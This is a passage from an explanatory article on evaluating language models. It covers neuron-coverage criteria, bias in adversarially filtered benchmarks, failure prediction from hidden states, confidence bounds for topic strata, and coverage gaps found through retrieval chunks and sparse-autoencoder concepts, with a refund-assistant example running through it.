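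*m* ÷ (*k* + *m*) × (*u* − *r*)

If four steps have an average grade of 0.60 and an edit adds four plausible-looking "checks" with an average of 0.95, the overall average rises to 0.775. Adding steps can never raise the lowest grade, but the lowest grade is still not safe in general, because an edit can rewrite the weakest step.

Shihab and Afrin also show that coverage is a poor measure of the worst failure left. They simulated a grid of 576 cells, gave each cell a known severity, and cut the severity of every cell the search reached to almost zero. With 82% of cells covered, the worst remaining cell had 95% of the original maximum severity. At 96% coverage it had 62%, and with only one cell uncovered it had 15%.

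A search for variety does not need a grid. Sorokin and colleagues ran such a search on in-car assistants without one, and measured coverage afterwards by pooling the failures from all their methods and sorting them into types. A method with 100% coverage would therefore have found every type that any of the methods found, but it could still have missed types that none of them found. One of their case studies uses the same idea for safety testing.

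### When one model's mistakes decide the test

The shop can use a test set made up of its assistant's mistakes to repair that assistant, but using the same set to choose between it and another assistant would be unfair to the one whose mistakes were collected.

Suppose assistant A answers 950 of 1,000 random messages correctly, and assistant B answers 850. The testers then build a test set from only the 50 messages that A got wrong. A necessarily scores 0% on this set, while B gets 20 messages right and scores 40%, although B made three times as many mistakes on the full 1,000. If the testers had instead used the 150 messages that B got wrong, A would have scored 80% and B 0%.

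Errors in the answer key make this worse. If the key is wrong for 20 of the 1,000 messages and A answers all 20 correctly, they count among A's 50 mistakes. The key is then wrong for 40% of the test set, compared with 2% of the original messages. These could even be the 20 messages that B gets "right", if B makes the same mistakes as whoever wrote the key.

Phang and colleagues measured such effects with AFLite, a program that removes easy items from an existing test set. It uses one model, the adversary, to convert each item into numbers, trains many simple classifiers on those numbers, and removes the items that most of these classifiers get right. The researchers ran AFLite with 18 different models as adversaries on two inference datasets and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, then tested the same 18 models on the remaining items.

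Stronger adversaries generally left harder items for all models. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI test set, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Accuracy fell most for models built on the same pretrained model as the adversary. The ranking of the other models also changed with the adversary, particularly on inference. On the multiple-choice questions, stronger models still tended to score higher.

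Some of this reordering has causes other than bias. After filtering with strong adversaries, the inference scores lay between roughly 35% and 45%, so a few answers could change a model's rank by several places. With 200 items, the margin of error on each score would be about seven points. AFLite also kept a disproportionate number of items on which human labellers disagreed. Phang and colleagues note that such disagreement can be genuine, but simple accuracy counts one side as wrong. They saw similar signs in ANLI and AdversarialQA, a set of reading questions that people wrote to fool three models. Two datasets are too few for a firm conclusion.

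Letting several models vote on which items to keep weakens the bias against the models used for selection, but doesn't remove it. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) considers benchmarks that keep the questions few models on a panel can solve. It finds that a panel member never scores higher when its own vote helps choose the questions than when an outside model votes in its place.

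A model can score lower on a test set if it helped select the messages. Suppose a panel of three models, including model A, keeps a message if at most one of them gets it right. The other two both fail on 40 messages, which stay whatever A does, and A gets 20 of them right. On another 100 messages, exactly one of the other two is right, so a message stays only if A fails. If A fails on 30 of these, the set has 70 messages and A scores 20 ÷ 70, or 29%. Now replace A on the panel with an outside model that also fails on 30 of the 100, and suppose A gets 18 of those 30 right. The set again has 70 messages, but A scores 38 ÷ 70, or 54%. The score is lower with A on the panel because, of the 100 messages, only those that A gets wrong are kept. This result holds only if the same answers are used for selection and scoring, since a model that answers again might get some of the messages right.

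The testers could therefore leave both A and B off the panel. Given what Phang and colleagues found, they should also leave out any model built on the same pretrained model as A or B.

Mixing in unfiltered messages only partly offsets the bias against A. If half the messages are random and half are ones A got wrong, A scores 47.5% and B 62.5%. A keeps the lead it has on random messages only if the ones it got wrong make up less than a fifth of the set. Reporting scores for the two groups separately avoids this problem and requires no more testing.

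A tester can also run the same search against each model, as Xiao and colleagues did, so that no model faces items chosen for another's mistakes. The success rate alone can still mislead, because it counts only the texts that a model got right at first. Suppose model A gets 95% of the texts right before the search and model B gets 85%. If the search succeeds against 80% of A's correct answers and 78% of B's, A still gets slightly more of all the texts right, at 0.95 × 0.20 = 19.0% compared with 0.85 × 0.22 = 18.7% for B.

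## Do tests that activate more of a model's neurons find more errors?

The methods described so far choose tests by their text or by the model's answers. A tester who has a copy of the model can also examine its internal computations. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of computing units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the layer before and passes on a single number, its activation. Testers can count the neurons that a set of tests activates, just as programmers count the lines of code that a test suite runs.

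Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea of testing a model by activating more of its neurons in *DeepXplore*, mostly for image models. Code coverage means little for such models. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They give the example of a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. If the network mistakes a face with a red nose for a car, random photographs are unlikely to reveal the error, because few of them show red noses.

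### Counting active neurons

A neuron counts as covered if at least one test pushes its activation above a threshold *t*:

neuron coverage = neurons with an activation above *t* on at least one test ÷ all neurons

Suppose the refund assistant had only four neurons, and the shop's testers sent it three messages:

| Message | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
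| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.25, the messages cover neurons 1, 2 and 3, so coverage is 75%. With a threshold of 0.70, they cover only neurons 1 and 2, so coverage is 50%. Message B adds no coverage at either threshold. If B is the only message that the assistant gets wrong, a tester who removes redundant tests by this measure will remove the one that reveals a fault.

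DeepXplore is a program that searches for errors. It takes several models trained for the same task and gradually changes an image until one model's output differs from the others', while also trying to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. In one case, a driving model correctly turned left, but on a slightly darker version of the same picture it turned right, into the guardrail. The program found thousands of errors in 15 models, and its inputs had 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random inputs. But the search also directly rewarded differences between the models' outputs, so these errors don't show that coverage helped. Pei and colleagues warned that high coverage alone might not reveal many errors. They included coverage to keep the search from finding the same fault repeatedly.

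### Finer ways to count

A single threshold treats an activation of 0.30 the same as one of 0.90. *k*-multisection coverage makes finer distinctions. The tester records each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data, divides that range into *k* equal sections, and counts how many sections the tests reach:

*k*-multisection coverage = sections reached ÷ (*k* × number of neurons)

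If all four neurons ranged from 0 to 0.8 in training and *k* is 4, the three messages reach 7 of 16 sections, or 44%. Message B now adds to the coverage, because it is the only one that puts neuron 1 between 0.4 and 0.6.

Boundary coverage looks outside the training range instead, and so picks up inputs that affect the model in ways its training data did not:

boundary coverage = (neurons pushed above their highest value + neurons pushed below their lowest) ÷ (2 × number of neurons)

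Message A raises neuron 1 to 0.90, above its maximum of 0.8, and no other activation leaves its range. Boundary coverage is therefore 1 out of 8, or 12.5%. A variant called strong activation coverage counts only activations above the maximum, which gives 1 out of 4.

Layer-covariance coverage, which researchers abbreviate to NLC, measures how the neurons in a layer vary together. The covariance of two neurons is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. The measure adds up the sizes of all these numbers within each layer, then adds up the layers:

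layer-covariance coverage = Σ over layers of Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(*nᵢ*, *nⱼ*)|

For neurons 1 and 2, the variances are 0.107 and 0.045. Their covariance is −0.06, and its absolute value counts twice because the sum includes each pair in both orders, so the total is 0.27. This measure needs no threshold and accounts for relationships between neurons that the other criteria ignore, but it is not a percentage, and adding a test can lower it. If the testers send message B a second time, the total falls to 0.21. A version called NLC+ skips any input that would lower the total, so its result depends on the order of the tests.

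### The dispute over image models

Researchers who first worked on these criteria assumed that a model tested with higher coverage was more likely to be reliable. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, checked this with 100 image models, 75 of which they had retrained on adversarial images. Neuron coverage had a correlation of between −0.16 and −0.29 with one of their robustness scores, which estimates how small a change to an image can alter the model's answer. Models with higher coverage were therefore, if anything, slightly less robust. When they added adversarial images to the test set, the rise in coverage did not predict how much more robust a model became after retraining on such images.

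The negative correlation provides little evidence about how to choose tests. Dong and colleagues ran the same test images on every model trained on the same dataset, so differences in coverage came from the models. A broader set of tests might still find more errors in any one model.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, came closer to testing that. They collected altered images that a model got wrong, separated those that raised coverage from those that didn't, and retrained models on each group. None of their 11 measures of model quality differed significantly between the two sets of retrained models. They also compared a coverage-guided search with gradient-based searches, which calculate the pixel changes that would most reduce the model's chance of a correct answer. The gradient-based searches found significantly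 more errors. They cite an earlier experiment in which rewarding a gradient-based search for higher coverage made it worse at finding errors.

One result was more favourable to the coverage-guided search. Retraining models on errors from the gradient-based searches did not fix the errors that the coverage-guided search had found, even when both kinds of search could make only simple pixel changes. The coverage-guided search therefore seems to have found different weaknesses. But Yang and colleagues did not include a random search that ignored coverage, and such a search might have found the same weaknesses.

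Guo and colleagues link a small dip in publications in 2021 to growing doubts about the criteria, and report that interest rose again from 2022.

### A version for transformers

Current language models are transformers, a type of network that uses attention to set how much each word influences the others. *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage* (Sekhon, Ji and colleagues, 2022) adapts *k*-multisection coverage to transformers and treats each attention weight between two word positions as another neuron. For BERT, with texts of up to 128 words or word parts, this gives about 1.3 million ordinary activations and 2.4 million attention weights, each with its range of values divided into sections.

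Many of these numbers have little to do with the task. Sekhon and colleagues therefore train an extra layer that blanks out as many words and pairs of words as it can without changing the model's predictions. Whatever it leaves in place counts as important. Mask neuron coverage is then

(word sections reached + λ × attention sections reached, for important words and pairs only) ÷ (all word sections + λ × all attention sections)

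where λ sets how much attention counts. The denominator still includes the unimportant words, so even a very thorough suite may score far below 100%.

They used the measure to shorten CheckList test suites by dropping every test that did not raise coverage. This removed over 60% of the tests on average. They also report that the remaining tests had a higher failure rate, by 13.78 percentage points for BERT and 7.29 for RoBERTa. These figures use the best of ten coverage thresholds for each kind of test. Averaged over all ten, the failure rate rose by 1.55 points for BERT and fell by 1.85 for RoBERTa.

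In an extreme best-case result, BERT's failure rate on tests that change a person's name rose from 5% to 100% at one threshold, probably because the filter left very few tests. Deleting tests at random would leave the failure rate unchanged on average, which is close to what the filter did, but Sekhon and colleagues did not try random deletion. When they used coverage to choose extra training examples, accuracy was within 0.1 points of that from random choice on both datasets.

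Coverage also barely changed with difficulty. Sekhon and colleagues calculated it for ANLI's three rounds of adversarial items and found 17.5% for the first round and 18.1% for the third, although the third was much harder for models.

### Seven criteria on language models

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of these criteria on transformers in *Antidote or Placebo?*, comparing seven criteria. Six are defined above: neuron, *k*-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage, NLC and NLC+. The seventh estimates the share of connections between neurons for which the tests reveal that one neuron influences the other.

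The paper's introduction mentions five models and four tasks, but the set-up lists six of each. The models are BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA. Four of the tasks involve classification: sorting news, judging sentiment, recognising duplicate questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other two are translation and summarisation.

To find out if coverage responds to errors, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 items that a model had answered correctly. They made one set of altered copies that the model still got right, which they call noise, and another that it got wrong. In their example, changing "How" to "Htow" made no difference to the model's answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" did. They then added each set to the originals and measured how much coverage rose. These are the results for GPT-2 and LLaMA, in percentage points:

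| Criterion | Rise after adding noise | Rise after adding errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| *k*-multisection, *k* = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Connections between neurons | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Ren and colleagues report the average extra rise from errors as 0.32% in their abstract and 0.28% in their results. The 33 pairs of figures in their table give an average of 0.23 points, with noise raising the measures by 4.6 points and errors raising them by 4.8. The discrepancy matters little, because about 95% of the rise came without any errors. The small extra rise is probably real for some criteria, because it was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons where a difference was possible, though never for NLC or NLC+.

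Coverage was better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with two suites made by altering a small sample of them, one of the same size and one larger. They expected coverage to be highest for the original texts and lowest for the smaller altered suite. On the classification tasks, with eleven settings of the criteria and three models, 26 of 33 cases followed that order. Three of the seven failures were for NLC or NLC+, and three were for neuron coverage at low thresholds. With translation and summarisation included, 44 of 55 cases followed the order, although the paper gives the total as 56.

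They also checked whether coverage reflects how balanced a test suite is across answer categories. In 30 of 33 cases, coverage rose when they doubled a suite drawn from one category, and rose more when the added items came from another category instead. With LLaMA, boundary coverage was 31.3% for 2,500 items from one category, 32.7% for 5,000 items from that category, and 45.0% for 2,500 items from each of two categories.

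The shop's testers would rarely need to measure neuron coverage to know how varied their messages are. They can count categories from the labels, and they know when they have made 5,000 messages by editing a few hundred. Coverage might be more useful for a large set of unlabelled messages, but Ren and colleagues did not compare it with simpler ways of measuring variety, such as comparing embeddings.

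Finally, they used coverage to guide a search for errors. Starting from 1,000 classification items, a program made 10,000 altered versions by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. In the guided runs, it kept altered items that raised coverage and altered them again.

| Guidance | Errors in 10,000 new inputs |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
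| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The gain from using all three is 4.56 percentage points, the figure given in the abstract. The introduction's figure of 3.35% doesn't match any result in the table. The combined search found 29% more errors than the unguided one. The 15 extra errors found using neuron coverage alone could easily be due to chance.

However, guidance may not be the only reason for the gain. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the unguided program edited only the original items, whereas the guided one could also edit items it had already changed. More edits increase the chance that the model answers wrongly, but also the chance that the correct answer has changed. Using three criteria also gives an item more ways to qualify for another round of edits. A fairer comparison would let the unguided program re-edit an equal number of randomly chosen items.

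All six models are old and small, dating from 2018 to 2023 and having between 12 million and 7 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues found similar patterns in BERT and in LLaMA, which is about 60 times as large, but this is weak evidence about frontier models. The criteria also require access to a model's activations, so a company that rents access to a closed model cannot calculate them.

### Why harmless noise does almost as well

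Part of the explanation is saturation. If a neuron becomes active on a share *p* of ordinary messages, the chance that at least one of *n* random messages activates it is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If a neuron responds to one message in a thousand, a test set of 5,000 messages has a 99.3% chance of activating it at least once. An ordinary test set can therefore activate nearly every neuron before anyone adds difficult inputs. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, the original items already covered 99.9% of BERT's neurons at a threshold of 0.50, so adding errors could hardly raise coverage. Dong and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the weak results on image models.

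Raising the threshold or dividing activations into more sections leaves more to cover, but it doesn't make the criterion sensitive to errors. All these criteria respond to activations that earlier tests have not produced. Unusual text, such as the equally unfamiliar "Htow" and "medicwne", tends to produce them whether or not the model handles it correctly. An ordinary message can get a wrong answer without producing any activation that counts as new, as message B did at both thresholds.

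Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the words in a text, which may also have hidden some errors. If one crucial word in a twenty-word message raises a neuron's activation to 1.0 and the others leave it at 0, the average is 0.05. The word would then barely affect measured coverage, even if it changed the model's answer.

Neurons also have no labels, so a tester who learns that neuron 48,112 is inactive doesn't know what new customer message to add to the suite. For this reason, some researchers measure coverage of concepts that they can read from a model's activations.

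### Predicting failures from one task's hidden states

In *Clotho*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) also examine the model's internal activity, but they use people's judgements of its answers to learn what success looks like on one task. They want to predict which inputs will fail before the model starts answering, so that testers can run and grade those first.

As a language model reads a message, each layer produces a list of numbers for each word, called a hidden state. Clotho uses the hidden state of the last word of the input, from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, because that state can reflect everything before it. The method works as follows:

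1. The tester supplies about ten inputs that the model handles correctly.
2. A program fits a Gaussian mixture model to the hidden states of the correctly handled inputs. This describes them as several overlapping clouds of points. The program compresses the hidden states first and adjusts the number of clouds as it goes.
3. It picks ten more inputs for labelling. Half are ones that could belong to more than one cloud, and half are far from anything already labelled.
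4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has 500 labelled inputs, then scores all the others.

An input with hidden state *h* gets the score

surprise = −log *p*(*h*)

where *p* is the density of the clouds at that point. If the density is 0.02 for one message and 0.0001 for another, their scores are 3.9 and 9.2, so the tester should check the second one first. This is still a measure of novelty, but a message is novel here only if it differs from messages that the model handled well on the same task.

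Yoon and colleagues tested Clotho on eight tasks, including repairing data files, correcting spelling and finding faulty lines of code, with open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. An input counted as passing if the model answered it correctly in at least six of ten runs. Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a random failing input gets a higher surprise score than a random passing one, so guessing would give 0.5. Clotho averaged 0.716 after labelling about 5.4% of the inputs. A simpler method, measuring distance from the centre of a single cloud, averaged 0.655.

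The difference between the two depended on the task. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | Clotho | Distance from one centre |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the odd numbers in a list | 0.790 | 0.609 |
| Repairing data files | 0.690 | 0.583 |
| Correcting spelling | 0.748 | 0.776 |
| Sorting news by topic | 0.618 | 0.557 |

The data files formed several separate clusters. The simpler method predicted that the model would fail on one of them because it was far from the centre, but the model handled most of that cluster's inputs correctly. The spelling inputs formed a single cluster, so fitting extra clusters did not help.

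Of the 100 inputs that Clotho ranked most likely to fail, about 80 failed on average, compared with 73 for the simpler method and 39 for a random ordering. The simpler method did better on news topics, where 60 to 65 of its top 100 inputs failed, compared with about 50 to 52 of Clotho's.

Two other baselines also used only the input. One, the probability of the input text, was almost useless. The other, a fixed version of the mixture model that labelled random inputs, did better than Clotho on some tasks. Methods that need the model's answers had an advantage on many tasks. The strongest compared the model's hidden states across ten answers to the same input. It tracked actual success rates better than any other method on six of eight tasks for Llama and five for Mistral, but Clotho was better at finding faulty code with all three open models. The methods often flagged different failures,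 so a tester who has the compute to generate the extra answers could combine them.

The scores also helped with closed models. Yoon and colleagues calculated them on the open models and used them to rank inputs for GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The top 100 inputs contained 42.5 failures on average, compared with 18.7 in random order. But the scores did not always help. With scores from Mistral, the top 500 data files contained about 8 that GPT-4o mini failed to repair, fewer than the 15 expected at random. All three closed models are small and inexpensive, so the scores might transfer less well to frontier models.

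Labelling 500 refund messages at three minutes per answer would take the shop 25 hours, or 250 if someone graded all ten answers to each message by hand. This effort is worth considering if the shop has many thousands of messages to search and nobody knows where the failures are. The shop should still grade a random sample to estimate how often the assistant is wrong. The failures among the messages that Clotho ranks highest may also have similar causes. Yoon and colleagues suggest choosing surprising inputs from different clouds to find a wider range of faults, but they have not tested this.

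## How much of their subject do existing benchmarks cover?

Clotho looks for inputs on which a particular model is likely to fail. A tester may instead start with a published benchmark and check which parts of its subject are missing. Nobody has a complete list of every question in medicine or programming, so researchers build their lists from sources a program can search: a collection of documents, the concepts inside a language model, or a user's description of a task.

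### Topics in a collection of documents

In a retrieval benchmark, a system receives a query and has to find the relevant documents in a fixed collection, so the collection can supply the list of topics. Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Averages*, made such lists for three benchmarks. One is NFCorpus, which has 323 queries and about 3,600 medical documents. Their method, semantic stratification, works as follows:

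1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, lists the important terms in each document and describes each one briefly. NFCorpus has about 24,000 different terms.
2. A program compares embeddings of the terms and their descriptions, and links each term to as many as 50 similar ones.
3. A clustering program divides this network into groups of closely linked terms. One group contains fruit juices, wine, smoothies and bladder infections, which researchers often study together with cranberry juice.
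4. A document belongs to every cluster that contains one of its terms. A query touches a cluster if it contains one of that cluster's terms.

The two main measures are

minimum coverage = clusters touched by at least one query ÷ all clusters

sufficient coverage = documents in clusters with at least five queries ÷ all documents

The researchers then had a language model write new queries about documents in neglected clusters, and kept the queries that added most to coverage. The table compares the original queries with a similar number of generated ones.

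| Benchmark | Minimum coverage, original | Minimum coverage, generated | Sufficient coverage, original | Sufficient coverage, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 51% | 90% | 11% | 53% |
| FiQA (finance) | 61% | 100% | 38% | 56% |
| SciDocs (science) | 89% | 99.7% | 48% | 65% |

For NFCorpus, 51% means the original queries miss 182 clusters. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of missed clusters as 42, perhaps because there it matched queries to clusters through each query's relevant documents, which would reach many more clusters.

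Several of the missed clusters concern research methods, including one on statistical methods with 470 documents. Medical papers mention hazard ratios whether or not anybody searches for them, so whether this is a real gap depends on who uses the system. A researcher may want to find papers by method, but a patient looking for advice about diet probably does not.

If users do ask about a missing topic, the average score is biased. Suppose 50% of the refund shop's messages are about returns, 30% about warranties and 20% about delivery, and the assistant gets 90%, 60% and 80% of these right. Its true accuracy is 79%. A benchmark with 70% returns questions, 30% delivery questions and none on warranties would put it at 87%. The general formula is

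bias = Σ (share of the test − share of real queries) × accuracy on the topic

which here gives 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Adding more questions in the same proportions would not reduce it.

It is unclear whether better coverage would change conclusions about retrieval systems, because Klearman and colleagues compared systems only on two clusters that the original NFCorpus queries had missed, not on the full set of generated queries. They scored each system from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the most relevant documents came near the top of the first ten results.

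| Missed cluster | Comparing embeddings | Matching words | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer cell lines | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Statistical methods | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The combined system came first both times, and the other two swapped places. The paper reports that systems do worst on poorly covered topics, but cancer cell lines are an exception, so filling gaps could raise or lower a score. The only reported change of winner came from weighting every cluster equally in the original queries, which raised the share of resampled test sets on which one embedding model beat another from 32% to 63%.

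Topic also explains little of the variation in scores. Among NFCorpus queries, the standard deviation for the embedding system was 0.31 overall and 0.29 within clusters, so the variance was roughly an eighth lower within clusters. Average scores differed more, from 0.25 to 0.62, when the researchers grouped queries by how widely their relevant documents were spread across clusters and how well the query's own clusters matched them. A suite could therefore cover every topic but include only easy questions about each. However, the measure of spread always gives a query with one relevant document the maximum score of 1, because it divides the number of different clusters by the total obtained by counting each document's clusters separately.

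Language models wrote the new queries and judged which documents were relevant, without a human check. But the clusters helped the researchers find faulty items in the original benchmark. One query is just "Arkansas", and its supposedly relevant documents describe research done there without naming the state.

### What a few tests can establish

Five queries may be enough to call a cluster "sufficiently" covered, but they are weak evidence that a system handles it well. If a cluster has no queries, a tester has no data for estimating how well the system handles it. The tester can assume that the cluster resembles its neighbours, but the results can't confirm that assumption.

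Suppose a system passes *n* independent tests drawn at random from one stratum. If its true failure rate there is *p*, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The approximation is good for about 30 tests or more, and too high below that.

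| Passes without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as | 3 ÷ *n* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | over 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Even new benchmarks often have only a few questions on some topics. *KLEAR* (2026), a set of Korean questions, has 105 on language and culture, four on education and two on labour and employment. A model that got all of them right could still fail about 3% of similar questions on language and culture, 53% on education and 78% on labour. These figures apply only to questions selected in the same way, because the builders chose source questions that Korean models had answered incorrectly.

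Drug-safety researchers use the same bound when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as one age group. The most common formula for confidence intervals fails when every answer is right, because it gives a margin of error of zero however few answers there are. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead, which remain sensible with small samples.

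The bound assumes independent tests, so fifty refund messages from one template may provide little more evidence than one message. It also applies to only one stratum at a time. To be 95% confident about 20 strata together, a tester can divide the 5% chance of error evenly among them, which raises the bound for each stratum from 3 ÷ *n* to about 6 ÷ *n*.

Thorough coverage takes many queries. Showing that a failure rate is below 5% takes 59 passes in a row. NFCorpus has about 370 clusters, so doing this for each one would take almost 22,000 queries, assuming that a tester can mark every result as a pass or a failure, but the benchmark has only 323. Testers who can't run that many queries could merge clusters, although they may then miss a small topic on which the system fails.

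### Passages that a system retrieves

A smaller unit than the topic is the passage. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program cuts documents into short passages called chunks, finds the few that are most similar to a user's question, and gives them to a language model along with the question. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, measure how much of the collection a test suite reaches:

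chunk coverage = chunks retrieved by at least one test ÷ all chunks

Coverage can be measured and raised without an answer key. If the shop's policy and help pages are split into 100 chunks and every test retrieves the same three, coverage is 3%, however good the answers are. To raise it, a program can list the unretrieved chunks and have a language model write a question for each that requires it. The program then runs the new questions and repeats until coverage reaches a target or the budget runs out.

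Kim and colleagues wrote questions this way for a collection of hospital records and used existing questions for four sets of financial documents. They retrieved three chunks for each question.

| Collection | Chunks | Questions | Coverage with all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV (hospital records) | 2,160 | 1,709 | 25% |
| ConvFinQA | 13,444 | 3,454 | 13% |
| FinQA | 16,940 | 6,251 | 17% |
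| TAT-DQA | 16,552 | 9,059 | 24% |
| VQAonBD | 5,722 | 9,813 | 38% |

The ConvFinQA questions could have retrieved up to 10,362 different chunks but retrieved only about 1,800. Some of the rest may be boilerplate that doesn't need testing. The hospital result is more worrying, because the program aimed its questions at unretrieved chunks and still reached only a quarter of the collection. When a question written for one chunk retrieves three others, either the question was too vague or the retriever missed the right chunk. Only a retriever miss is a fault in the system, but the coverage figure doesn't distinguish it from a vague question.

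The researchers then reordered the questions so that each one added as many new chunks as possible. Random order needed 1.4 to 2.1 times as many questions to reach half of the final coverage, which is expected because the new order was designed to increase coverage quickly. More importantly, they tested whether the new order also found faults sooner, using a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when faults appear earlier. For the financial documents, the new order scored 10% to 25% higher than random order. For the hospital records, the difference ranged from 3% lower to 22% higher, depending on the kind of failure. When a stronger model wrote the hospital questions, the new order scored higher than random order for every kind of failure.

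Part of this gain comes from how faults were defined. Kim and colleagues counted two failing questions as one fault if the similarity of their retrieved chunks was above 0.8, where similarity is the number of chunks they shared divided by the number of distinct chunks they retrieved between them. Each question retrieved three chunks, so two different sets could score at most 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, and only questions with identical chunks counted as the same fault. A question that retrieves a new chunk therefore can't repeat an earlier fault, but a randomly chosen question can. Favouring new chunks would have improved the score even if failures had been spread at random. The researchers report almost the same results for thresholds from 0.6 to 1.0, but with three chunks per question, these thresholds all apply nearly the same rule. Grouping failures by cause, without looking at the retrieved chunks,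 would be a fairer test.

### Concepts inside a model

Many benchmarks have no document collection behind them. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* takes its list from a language model's own activations, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small neural network that rewrites the activations at one layer as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the originals from that list. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which applies the same kind of network to slightly different inputs, writes the two steps as

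*f*(*x*) = σ(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *f*(*x*) *W*_dec + *b*_dec

Here *x* is the input, *f*(*x*) is the long list and *x̂* is the reconstruction. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the weights *W* and *b* to bring *x̂* close to *x*. Because only a few numbers can be active at once, each tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as football news. Another language model labels each number based on the texts that activate it most. Researchers call these numbers concepts, and the main analysis uses about 45,000 of them from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

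The coverage of a concept in a benchmark is

coverage = the concept's total activation over all items ÷ the average total for all concepts

An item's activation is an average over its words, so longer items don't count for more. If four concepts have totals of 12, 6, 2 and 0, dividing by the average of 5 gives coverage of 2.4, 1.2, 0.4 and 0. A value of 1 therefore means average coverage, not complete coverage as it would in the earlier measures, which were shares of a list. The researchers averaged each concept's coverage over ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and bias, and called a concept missing if its average was below *e*⁻⁵, or about 0.007.

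A few concepts, such as discussions of English football and the start of a new conversation, had very high coverage, but most had little. Of the 45,000 concepts, 314 were missing from all ten benchmarks, including "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements" and "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30% of the concepts.

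Most of those omissions are probably harmless. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each concept could plausibly affect accuracy on each benchmark. Gemini judged only 4.9% of Llama's concepts relevant to WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, and 9.8% relevant to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The highest share for any of the ten benchmarks was 34.5%. An analysis with another model found that a benchmark of social situations lacked code comments, a concept it has no reason to cover.

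The 314 concepts missing everywhere are better candidates, but some may appear missing only because of the method. For these ten benchmarks, the researchers measured activations on the questions and not on the models' answers, so a concept for an assistant explaining itself would be rare even if the benchmark elicited such explanations. Labels can also be misleading, as with one concept labeled as photo editing that turned out to respond to editing scripts and image data in plain text.

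Evidence that a benchmark is missing a concept is most convincing when someone can confirm it without the autoencoder. The researchers did this for two well-known benchmarks outside the ten. In SWE-Bench, which tests models on repairing real software, "compilation" and "computer security" had very low coverage, and none of the benchmark's twelve source projects is a compiler or a security tool. In MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, low coverage for certain pairs of concepts suggested that some historical events were missing. A keyword search and a manual review then found no questions on the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring.

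The coverage figures barely changed when the researchers repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the items. Replacing Llama's autoencoder with one for Gemma 2 2B produced similar themes but not the same concepts. The list of gaps is therefore a good source of ideas to check, but the exact number, 314, depends on the dictionary and the threshold.

Weighting a model's scores by the same activations shows which concepts it does badly on, although a low score may only mean that a concept appears in hard questions. Qwen3-4B scored poorly on a concept for foreign names, so one follow-up tested it on a single logic puzzle. The model was right eight times out of ten when the characters had no names and three times out of ten when they were called Omar and Mahmoud. A difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the test needs repeating with more puzzles.

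### Searching benchmarks for a stated use

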